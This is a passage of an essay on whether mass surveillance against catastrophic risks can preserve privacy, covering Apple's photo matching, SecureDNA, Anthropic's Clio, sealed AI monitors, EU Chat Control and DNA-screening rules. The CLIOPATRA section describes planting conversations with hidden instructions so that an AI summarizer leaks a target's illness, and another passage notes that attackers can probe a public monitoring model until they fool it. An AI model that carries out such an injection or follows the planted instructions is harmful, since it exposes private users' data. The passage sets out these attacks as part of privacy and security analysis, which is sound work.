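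The economist Bryan Caplan gave the best-known version of this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian regimes have rarely fallen to popular uprisings, so he focused on the other ways they end. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed their control after leaders who believed less in the system came to power. Caplan argued that better surveillance would help rulers spot disloyal successors, medicine might keep a leader alive much longer, and a world government would have no foreign rival to defeat it or show its subjects a better life. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

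Nobody can check that figure, but a calculation shows why the duration matters. If a regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average and has about a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. If surveillance cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the average becomes 1,000 years, and the regime has a 37 percent chance of surviving that long, compared with about one in 600 million at the 2 percent rate.

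In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could push the yearly chance much lower. A human dynasty drifts because each generation understands its founder's wishes a little differently. AI systems could store a precise record of those wishes, copy it without errors and consult it indefinitely. They could also staff the army and the police, so the regime would no longer depend on people like the soldiers and clerks who stopped obeying in past revolutions. But a system that never changes its aims might cope badly with events its founder didn't foresee, and software that controls everything is a single point of failure, vulnerable to sabotage and error.

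The devastation Bostrom wants surveillance to prevent falls well short of extinction, so the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny may allow no recovery, which is why he counts permanent lock-in as an existential risk. A surveillance system that prevented a recoverable disaster but slightly raised the chance of an unrecoverable one could do more harm than good, even if the recoverable disaster was much more likely. This argument doesn't apply if the black ball would kill everyone.

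### Watching the watchers

Bostrom concedes that even a system built in advance and left mostly idle may make oppression more likely. He hopes that technical and institutional safeguards could make such a system "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but leaves open how likely that is. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

Smith (2020), in *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance*, agrees that modern state surveillance is a serious potential source of domination. But he thinks it can also prevent domination, for instance by private criminals, so blocking it with technology may be wrong. He proposes making technology companies legally liable for failing to protect the people whose data they pass to the state. This would give the companies a reason to side with civil society groups against excessive demands.

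In *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, Hoye and Monaghan (2018) share Smith's republican ideals but are less hopeful. They argue that surveillance power has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally rely on to check power, and they propose stronger privacy and new bodies dedicated to opposing surveillance power.

The American record offers evidence for both sides. Anderson writes that the NSA began in 1952 with a secret presidential order and worked without legislative oversight until the scandals of the mid-1970s. Congress then created a secret court to approve the agency's domestic surveillance, and four years later the journalist James Bamford reported that the court had granted every request. When it emerged in 2005 that telephone companies had helped the agency spy without warrants, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, which would have defeated a scheme like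 Smith's. After Snowden, however, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records within two years. Anderson concludes that citizens can't rely on politics and need encryption, but oversight did work, though slowly and only after someone revealed the surveillance.

In each of these cases, outsiders found out through journalists or insiders who talked to them. Baltimore stopped its first surveillance flights only after the press discovered them. Total observation would make such discoveries much harder, because it would record meetings between officials and reporters, and the people with the most to hide would control the recordings. An independent auditor would have a similar problem, because she would live and work under the system she was supposed to audit. Huemer wants government officials especially to be monitored, which would help if someone outside the government could see the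 results.

The sealed guardian would protect the whistleblower if it shared nothing it observed and did not interfere with her meeting. It might even be safer for her than today's phones. But she would have to trust that no one had secretly altered it, and people usually learn of such alterations from whistleblowers like her.

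## Can dangerous acts be detected without exposing everyone else?

Over decades, cryptographers have developed tools that let a machine report one fact about a person and nothing else, and others that let outsiders check that the machine does only what its operators promised. If these tools worked well enough, a guardian could learn that somebody was growing a deadly virus in a rented unit without learning anything about the neighbors.

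A bomb-sniffing dog comes close to detecting danger without exposing everyone else. It checks every bag, but its handler learns only which ones smell of explosives. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency, which means designing an information flow so that it reveals what an agreed purpose needs and nothing else. Eric Drexler, who suggested the term, applies the idea to surveillance in his AI Prospects essay *Security without Dystopia*. He thinks people see only a choice between invasive monitoring and vulnerability because they make unstated assumptions about how a monitoring system handles and releases the information it collects.

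### Four problems and five guarantees

Suppose a camera recorded a man threatening his partner in their kitchen, and the police want the video as evidence. Once they have it, no technical barrier stops them from keeping it or sharing it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. The bundling problem is that the video also shows who visited that day and what medicine is on the shelf. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, which is that whoever stores the video could alter it before handing it over, and the police couldn't tell. An inspector could guard against all of this, but she would have to see the video too and could misuse it herself, which is called the recursive oversight problem.

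Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five guarantees, which they illustrate with a letter.

| Guarantee | What it ensures | For a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information can't read it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | Those who receive the result can't work out the rest | Leaving private details out |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The signature |
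| Output verification | The processing followed the agreed rules | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the agreed consent | A safe with a combination lock |

The main tool for input privacy is secure computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without seeing the data. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* gives an example. The owner of the number 5 hides it by splitting it into −1 and 6, giving one part to Alex and the other to Bob, and asking each to double his part. They return −2 and 12, which add to 10, so they have doubled a number that neither of them knows. Programs consist of arithmetic, so in principle any program can run this way. In practice, the parties must exchange so many messages that large computations become very slow.

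Differential privacy limits what published results reveal about any one person. If the average age of 1,000 students is 27, and the average without one of them is 26.98, anyone who knows both averages can work out that the student is 47. Adding random noise to the answers prevents this, and in a large group the noise mostly cancels out. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the designers choose. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

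Zero-knowledge proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman says she can color a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match. She shuffles the colors at random, colors the map and covers every country with a coin. A doubter picks two neighbors, and she uncovers them. He sees two different colors but learns nothing about the rest of the map. If the map has 100 borders and she is bluffing, he has at least a 1 percent chance of catching her in each round. After 1,000 rounds, with the colors reshuffled each time, a bluffer would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of escaping. Similar methods could let a customer prove that she is old enough to drink without showing her date of birth. They could also let the operators of a monitoring system prove that it ran the agreed program without revealing the data.

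### Matching photos against a list

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known child sexual abuse images among photos stored in iCloud, without learning anything about users' other photos. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) outlined the four-step method, and a longer security review, Apple (2021), gave the details.

1. Child safety organizations convert abuse images they already know into numbers called hashes. Apple's program, NeuralHash, gives two versions of a picture the same hash even if someone has cropped one or removed its color. Apple keeps only hashes that organizations under at least two different governments have submitted, and stores them on every phone in unreadable form.
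2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone compares its hash with the list by private set intersection, a type of secure computation that finds what two sets have in common and hides the rest. The phone doesn't learn the result. It encrypts the result and a small copy of the picture in a "safety voucher".
3. Each matching voucher contributes one share of a key. Apple can open the matching vouchers only when an account has enough shares, initially 30.
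4. A second program checks the matches with a different hash, and then an employee looks at them. If they are abuse images, the employee disables the account and reports it to a child safety organization that works with the police.

The third step uses threshold secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is a point on the line. One point leaves every height possible, but any two points determine the line. For a threshold of 30, the method uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. To stop Apple from counting matches before they reach the threshold, each phone would also mix in fake vouchers.

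Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed one false match per million photos and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with 100,000 photos has about a 10 percent chance of a single false match and practically no chance of reaching the threshold of 30, if the errors are independent. They might not be, because NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same hash. A burst of nearly identical snapshots could all match by mistake, leaving only the second hash and the employee to catch the error.

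This accuracy comes from repetition. A threshold of 30 works for people who collect abuse images because a collector has many of them, but the man in the kitchen attacks once. A guardian could apply a threshold to violence only if the preparation left many separate traces, as the biologist's six months of purchases might.

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to a list of earlier posts in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

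### Screening DNA orders

The biologist needs genetic material, and many researchers buy theirs from companies that make DNA to order. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks these orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Customers don't want outsiders to see their orders, which may contain trade secrets. The list also has to stay secret, because an attacker could use it to learn which sequences to avoid.

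The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, mostly 30 or 42 letters of DNA long, and turns each piece into a number, M. Comparing these numbers directly with the list wouldn't keep the sequences secret, because someone could convert every possible short piece and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore mixes in a secret key, k, that neither the company nor the database holds. A separate keyserver applies the key without seeing the order.

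In the standard version of this trick, the company picks a random number b and sends the keyserver M^b. The keyserver raises this to the power k and returns M^(bk). The company then removes b to get M^k. The arithmetic is chosen so that computing a power is easy but recovering the exponent is practically impossible, so the keyserver never learns M and the company never learns k. The database holds the dangerous sequences in the same scrambled form, so it can look for a match without knowing what was ordered or which sequences are dangerous. It replies that the order is accepted, denied or subject to an alert.

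A corrupt keyserver could use k to unscramble everything. SecureDNA prevents this by splitting k among several keyservers with the same kind of threshold sharing as in Apple's plan, so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the shares change. An order that contains nothing dangerous reveals little more than its length to the database.

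Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It denied 0.41 percent of the genes, all of them closely related to the hazards they matched. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be denied at first. A mistaken denial would do little harm, since the customer would face a delay and not a police visit, and laboratories with permission to work on a pathogen can attach a digital exemption to their orders.

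Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the software independently in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They found that the keyservers and the database couldn't confirm which company was contacting them. An attacker who lured a company's software to a corrupt server could pose as that company and get around the query limits, which exist to stop people from reconstructing the list. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. The researchers didn't break the cryptography, and customers' orders would have stayed secret even if the encrypted connections between the computers had failed completely.

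SecureDNA could stop the biologist if she ordered a listed sequence from a company that uses it. She could instead order from a company that doesn't screen, or buy her own DNA-making machine for less than $50,000. Baum and colleagues also expect AI tools for designing proteins to gradually undermine screening, because a newly designed sequence may not be on any list.

### A sealed AI that returns only a verdict

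List matching can't recognize that somebody is growing a virus, because that takes interpretation. Existing forms of secure computation are far too slow to interpret hours of video. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted go-between. The parties agree on which model to use, its instruction, the data it may read and the answers it may give.

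Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a landlord who worries about damage to a business property and a tenant who doesn't want to be watched. At the end of each day, an AI model examines the camera recordings. It can answer only yes or no, and it alerts both sides only if the space is severely damaged. The model must keep no memory of what it sees, and everyone must be able to check that the hardware runs the agreed model with the agreed instruction. The researchers also imagine an extreme version in which engineers X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals and erase its memory after every use.

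A guardian could use the same arrangement. A police force and a civil liberties group might agree to instruct a model to answer yes only if somebody is growing a dangerous pathogen without permission. But Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will interpret a phrase like "severely damaged" correctly. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether maps like the one above had valid colorings, and it got only 35 percent right. Current models are much more capable, so this is mainly evidence that the problem was real in 2025, but there is still no proof that a better model will answer correctly.

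The hardware was also incomplete. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips didn't keep data in memory confidential, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on to clear the memory. Openness may remain a problem after the hardware improves. Outsiders can check the system fully only if its model is public, but then attackers can download the model and practice until they find behavior that fools it.

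### Patterns without people

Companies already use AI to read private conversations and report only general patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. One model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In one test, Clio recovered the topics of about 20,000 artificial conversations with 94 percent accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

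Clio doesn't need a list of what to look for, so it can reveal misuse that nobody anticipated. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, which was hard to see in any single conversation. But Clio could not have found the farmer in Brazil whom police accused of planning to kill his son. His conversations came from one account, and Clio discards groups that small to protect users' privacy.

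Clio's protections also have no formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack by people who know a few facts about a target, such as age, sex and one symptom. They plant conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to reveal details. The number planted is one fewer than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it. On a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack extracted the target's illness in up to 65 percent of cases, and almost none of its answers were wrong.

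Anthropic acknowledged the risk. In August 2026 it began letting outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent testers had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't consider that researchers, or people they know, could plant conversations before a study. How practical the attack is depends on how many conversations an attacker can insert without Anthropic noticing.

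*Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal protections with differential privacy, partly by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), a model receives only totals that are already differentially private and describes them in words, so it has no private data to leak.

Differential privacy works so well here because it makes individuals undetectable, which also makes it useless for finding an attacker. With ε set to 1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. If such a system raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, its chance of detecting a real attacker is at most 0.27 percent. Catching 99 percent of attackers at that false-alarm rate would require an ε of about 7, while OpenMined suggests 1 or even 0.1 for sensitive data. This limit follows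 from the definition of differential privacy, so no better algorithm can avoid it. A guardian that finds individuals has to expose something about them, and its design can only limit what and how much.

### One bit per person per day

Suppose every home, street and workplace has sensors that feed a sealed AI. Every midnight it sends out one bit for each person on Earth, a 1 if that day's recordings of them fit an agreed description of preparing a mass killing and a 0 if they don't. For 8 billion people, the output is one gigabyte a day.

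Only the bits leave the machine, so details of quarrels, illnesses and prayers stay inside it. Since nearly everyone gets a 0, a 0 reveals almost nothing. Even if somebody tampered with the AI, the bits would limit how much it could leak, whereas a live feed has no comparable limit. Over 80 years, a person's bits add up to about 3,700 characters, or a little over a page of text, so the machine could leak no more than that about anyone, as long as nothing else escapes.

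An output of 1 reveals much more, because somebody has to act on it. The police receive a name without an explanation, so they must question the person, search the home or open the recordings. The recordings would show the whole day, which brings back the bundling problem. At the daily false-positive rate of 0.1 percent assumed earlier, almost everyone would eventually be falsely flagged. At one in a million per day, fewer than 2 percent of people would be falsely flagged in 50 years. So the privacy of a sealed monitor depends on its accuracy as well as its cryptography. Its designers could put a second, more careful check inside the seal, or let flagged people decide whether to open their recordings to clear themselves, though refusing would probably look suspicious.

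Changing the description does the most damage. Suppose the operators replace "preparing a mass killing" with "attending an unauthorized prayer meeting". The hardware, the encryption and the single bit stay the same, but the list of people marked 1 is now a list of believers. An operator who could change the question every day could learn 365 facts a year about everyone, and 33 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person among 8 billion. Drexler's proposal limits how many questions investigators may ask, through a "query budget", and requires several parties to each use a key to approve sensitive actions. Both rules would help here, but only if they also apply to changes in the question.

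A report at midnight might be soon enough to stop the biologist, who needs six months, but it would be too late in the kitchen, where the guardian has only minutes to act. Sending one bit every ten seconds might help there, but the extra capacity would let a corrupted system leak about 1,000 characters a day about each person.

### Who controls the list, the seal and the verdict?

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers criticized Apple's plan and client-side scanning in general, which searches data on a person's own device and can therefore examine messages before they are encrypted. They argued that it would let authorities search private data without suspicion or a warrant, that offenders could evade it, and that only policy would keep it from expanding to other content. Apple had addressed part of this in advance by designing its software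 to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so people could avoid it by turning iCloud Photos off. But offenders could easily do the same, and a government that wanted to stop them would ask Apple to scan the rest of the phone.

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest co-wrote "Bugs in Our Pockets," a paper that opposes scanning files on people's phones, and he also helped design SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. These positions are consistent because a company must read a DNA order to fill it, so screening adds little exposure. No company needs to see a photo that stays on a phone, so scanning would newly expose it.

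Secret changes to the list are harder to rule out. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. Apple replied that no government could add an image on its own, that every phone would carry the same list, and that users could compare the list's fingerprint with a published one. Auditors could confirm that the list came only from the organizations' submissions, but not what the images showed, because Apple didn't have them. If somebody added a political cartoon, the last safeguards would be an employee recognizing that it wasn't abuse and Apple's promise to refuse any order to report it anyway.

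A sealed AI may do better on this point because its instruction is in ordinary language, so newspapers could print it and citizens could debate it. Publishing the instruction works less well for biology, where a precise description of a dangerous experiment could help someone carry it out. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA so that nobody needs to know the full list, which protects the secrets but also makes a wrongful entry hard to spot. That seems acceptable for a refused DNA order but would not be for an arrest.

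Lists also miss harms that nobody has described yet, which are the ones Bostrom worries about most. Baum and colleagues suggest that companies could log the designs people make with AI protein tools, and keep encrypted records of DNA orders that trusted parties could unlock after a catastrophe. The records would help identify the attacker, but too late to protect the first victims. A broad instruction such as "report anything that could kill thousands" would cover new dangers, but the AI would have to guess more often, and each false alarm would expose somebody harmless.

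Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can learn a sealed system's secrets without opening it, by measuring how long a chip takes to compute, how much power it uses or what electromagnetic signals it gives off. Such attacks are easier with physical access to the machine, which the operator always has. SecureDNA reduces this risk by dividing its key among independent servers. A sealed AI is harder to divide because it has to see the whole scene at once, though independent groups could at least share control of the building and the power supply.

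Even perfect privacy technology doesn't settle who should receive the results. Trask and colleagues point out that a malicious company could analyze people's online activity with flawless privacy protections and still use the results to manipulate them. Requiring five keys instead of one doesn't protect people any better if the government appoints every keyholder. Drexler acknowledges that large systems would also be complex, prone to failure and hard to trust.

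### The European Union's message-scanning proposal

The European Union has been arguing about many of these questions since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation, widely known as Chat Control, to combat child sexual abuse. The original version included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A service can't check these messages on its own servers, so it would have to scan them on people's devices.

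In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that did not require scanning. Critics quoted by Tsai argued that it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported from leaked documents that by June 2026 the central dispute was whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan only suspects. This was again a choice between mass and targeted surveillance. The same month, Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) described an attempt to restore the temporary rules that had allowed voluntary scanning. In July the EU adopted a new interim regulation, valid until April 3, 2028.

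Talks on the permanent law stalled again on September 29, when the sixth round ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the proposal and a former member of the European Parliament, credited public pressure and the Parliament's firmness for the outcome (Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*).

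By late November, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the Chat Control law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether voluntary scanning may look for new images and for adults grooming children, and whether a judge must approve targeted scanning. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss their position on December 2, and the next talks are scheduled for December 8. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that on the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

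Matching known images of child sexual abuse can be extremely accurate, as Apple's tests suggest, but finding new images or recognizing grooming requires software that classifies content. If that software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 messages, a service carrying a billion messages a day would produce a million false alarms every day.

### Is it still total observation?

A sealed AI in every room would limit what other people learn, but it would still observe everything, even if it sent out only one bit a day.

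| Design | What the machine reads | What comes out | Could it stop the biologist? | Total observation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo matching | Photos on their way to iCloud | Matches, once an account has 30 | No | No |
| SecureDNA | DNA orders | Accepted, alert or denied | Yes, if she orders a listed sequence from a company that screens | No |
| Clio | Conversations with one chatbot | Descriptions of groups | No | No |
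| Sealed AI in every room | Everything people do | One bit per person per day | Probably, if the AI recognizes her work | Yes |

Sealing would still be a large improvement on Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, in which officers can watch a suspicious feed as soon as the software flags it. Under a sealed system with few false alarms, officials would never see into most people's homes. A curious employee could not look up a former girlfriend, and a thief who broke in would find no archive if the machine really kept none. This may be enough for people who mainly object to others learning their secrets.

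It does much less for people who object to being under someone's power, because whoever controls the instruction and the response could still turn the system against any group.

SecureDNA avoids most of this because it checks only DNA synthesis orders and has no access to the rest of the customer's life. This approach works for harms that require something distinctive to pass through a shop, laboratory or server. An assault in a kitchen requires no such thing, so detecting it in time to prevent it still takes a sensor in the room. If a couple chose to install one, it could at least be sealed and send its alarm only to a neighbor.

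## Which harms can be prevented without watching people?

SecureDNA needs data only on which DNA its customers order. Several other protections work on materials, machines, air or the causes of violence, and they also leave most of private life unobserved. Whether they could replace total observation depends on the harm, so it helps to test each against three cases: Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, the biologist who spends six months growing a deadly virus in a rented unit, and the man who attacks his partner in their kitchen.

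### Controlling what an attacker needs

A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or service that anyone preparing a particular harm has to use. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the clearest examples. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors compare each plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and point cameras at storage areas. Only the plant's workers give up any privacy. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation work for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

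Inspectors can miss material that a government hides. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Hiding an enrichment plant would be much harder for a private group than for a government.

Biology has no ingredient as scarce as plutonium, but most people who want a long piece of DNA with a particular sequence order it from a company. Bostrom suggests that governments could keep it that way by restricting who can buy synthesis machines and having a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service. No government has gone that far, though several are tightening the rules for sellers.

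### The rules on synthetic DNA

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and later tied screening to research funding. An executive order in 2025 then left the rules uncertain.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. CITI Program's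 *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The biologist in the rented unit pays for her own work, so none of this applies to her. Her supplier may screen every order because that is simpler than sorting customers by funding, but it doesn't have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on Science magazine, includes other objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins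 University notes that the policy covers only new machines, which leaves many older ones open to misuse, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch.

Technical progress is making these gaps more serious. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from short fragments, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless developers improve those methods. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security and aims by 2030 to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding one that missed the danger.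 Sentinel therefore also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, because someone who has to try several companies risks being reported to the authorities each time.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter supporting a legal requirement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. NTI notes that responsible DNA suppliers now have to compete with firms that skip the checks, which may help explain why some suppliers want regulation.

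Britain still relies on guidance for screening synthetic DNA. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells it in the country but creates no legal duty to screen. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law requiring customer checks and reports of suspicious requests.

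The European Union has proposed common rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The ministers' agreement described in ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* doesn't settle those rules, because it concerns an accompanying directive on genetically modified microorganisms and organs.

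The three governments have chosen the three options that RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and a mandatory rule. A rule in one large market can also affect suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep their American customers.

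### Licensed laboratories

Governments can also control who works with dangerous germs. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps anthrax or Ebola must register with the government, and its staff must pass an FBI background check. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a July policy that requires researchers, institutions and funders to assess and report on high-risk research.

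A license can't stop someone who never applies for one, like the biologist, and it may not stop someone who has one. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A panel of experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and found that they should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. Closer screening might have stopped him. It would have been intrusive, but only for the few people who had chosen to work with such material.

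Monrad and colleagues want to add more chokepoints, including contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. Each addition would hinder the biologist but also create more records on customers who are nearly all harmless. If investigators combined enough of these records, they would get the same kind of false alarms that defeated the search for terrorists.

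### Tools that refuse

A tool can be built so that it won't perform a harmful act for anyone. The new American policy requires this of new benchtop DNA synthesizers, which must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The machine has to send out some information about each job, though cryptography like SecureDNA's could hide most of it.

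Other limits work without an outside connection. In December 2016 a man drove a stolen truck into a Christmas market in Berlin. German media reported, citing investigators, that the truck's automatic brakes stopped it after 70 or 80 meters. The brakes, which engineers had installed to prevent accidents, needed no information about the driver or his motive. Twelve people died in the attack itself. Five months earlier, a man in Nice had driven a truck much farther through a crowd and killed 86. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the brakes can't explain the whole difference in deaths.

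The evidence is stronger for alcohol interlocks, which keep a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. A 2011 review by Elder and colleagues found that drivers with an interlock were typically 67 percent less likely to be rearrested for drunk driving than drivers with suspended licenses. The benefit disappeared once the device was removed, so interlocks prevented drunk driving without lastingly changing drivers' behavior.

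Limits built into a tool work when the tool can sense what makes an act harmful. A DNA synthesizer reads the sequence it is about to make, and a truck's radar detects an obstacle. A kitchen knife would have to distinguish a person from a piece of meat, and an attacker would have other weapons anyway. No one can add limits to the glass and batteries already in every home.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a related prototype, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden watermark into AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier could use the watermark to trace a design to a responsible tool. An attacker would choose a tool that doesn't add one, so a missing watermark would mean little until most designers used watermarks.

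### Defenses that work on everyone's attacks

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to get defenses ready before the weapons they defend against. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because the order still matters. He pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn, with elastic bands between some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along, and textures that hint at how harmful a ball is. He would accelerate the monitoring of disease outbreaks but be cautious about accelerating DNA synthesis machines.

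Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a broader program on a similar idea in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). He called it "d/acc". The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. It covers defenses against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom on who controls the defense. He prefers technologies that protect people without a powerful authority to run them, such as air filters. He also argues that freedom does better where defending is easier than attacking, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

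Defense suits the biologist's case because imperfect measures can together stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If better air in buildings halves the spread, each infects 1.5 others and the outbreak still grows. If a vaccine halves it again, each infects 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Each measure prevents only half of the infections, whereas a guardian facing 8,000 independent attackers would have to miss no more than about one in 76,000 to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

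Vaccines also have to arrive in time. International health organizations aim to develop a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every four days would, on paper, reach more than three billion cases. If filters and masks slowed the doubling to every eight days, it would reach about 580,000. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the first vaccine to complete a large trial was authorized about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extremely fast by earlier standards, and the vaccine was about 95 percent effective against illness in its main trial. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines had prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year.

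The evidence for cleaner air is weaker. A study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms found that mechanical ventilation reduced the risk of Covid infection by at least 74 percent, but only about 300 of the classrooms had it, and the schools that installed it may have differed in other ways. Brainard and colleagues' 2023 review of devices that filter or disinfect air found no strong evidence that they protect people outside the laboratory. These devices should work in principle, so the poor results may come from small studies, weak equipment or infections caught elsewhere. An attacker's germ might also spread in a way that filters don't affect.

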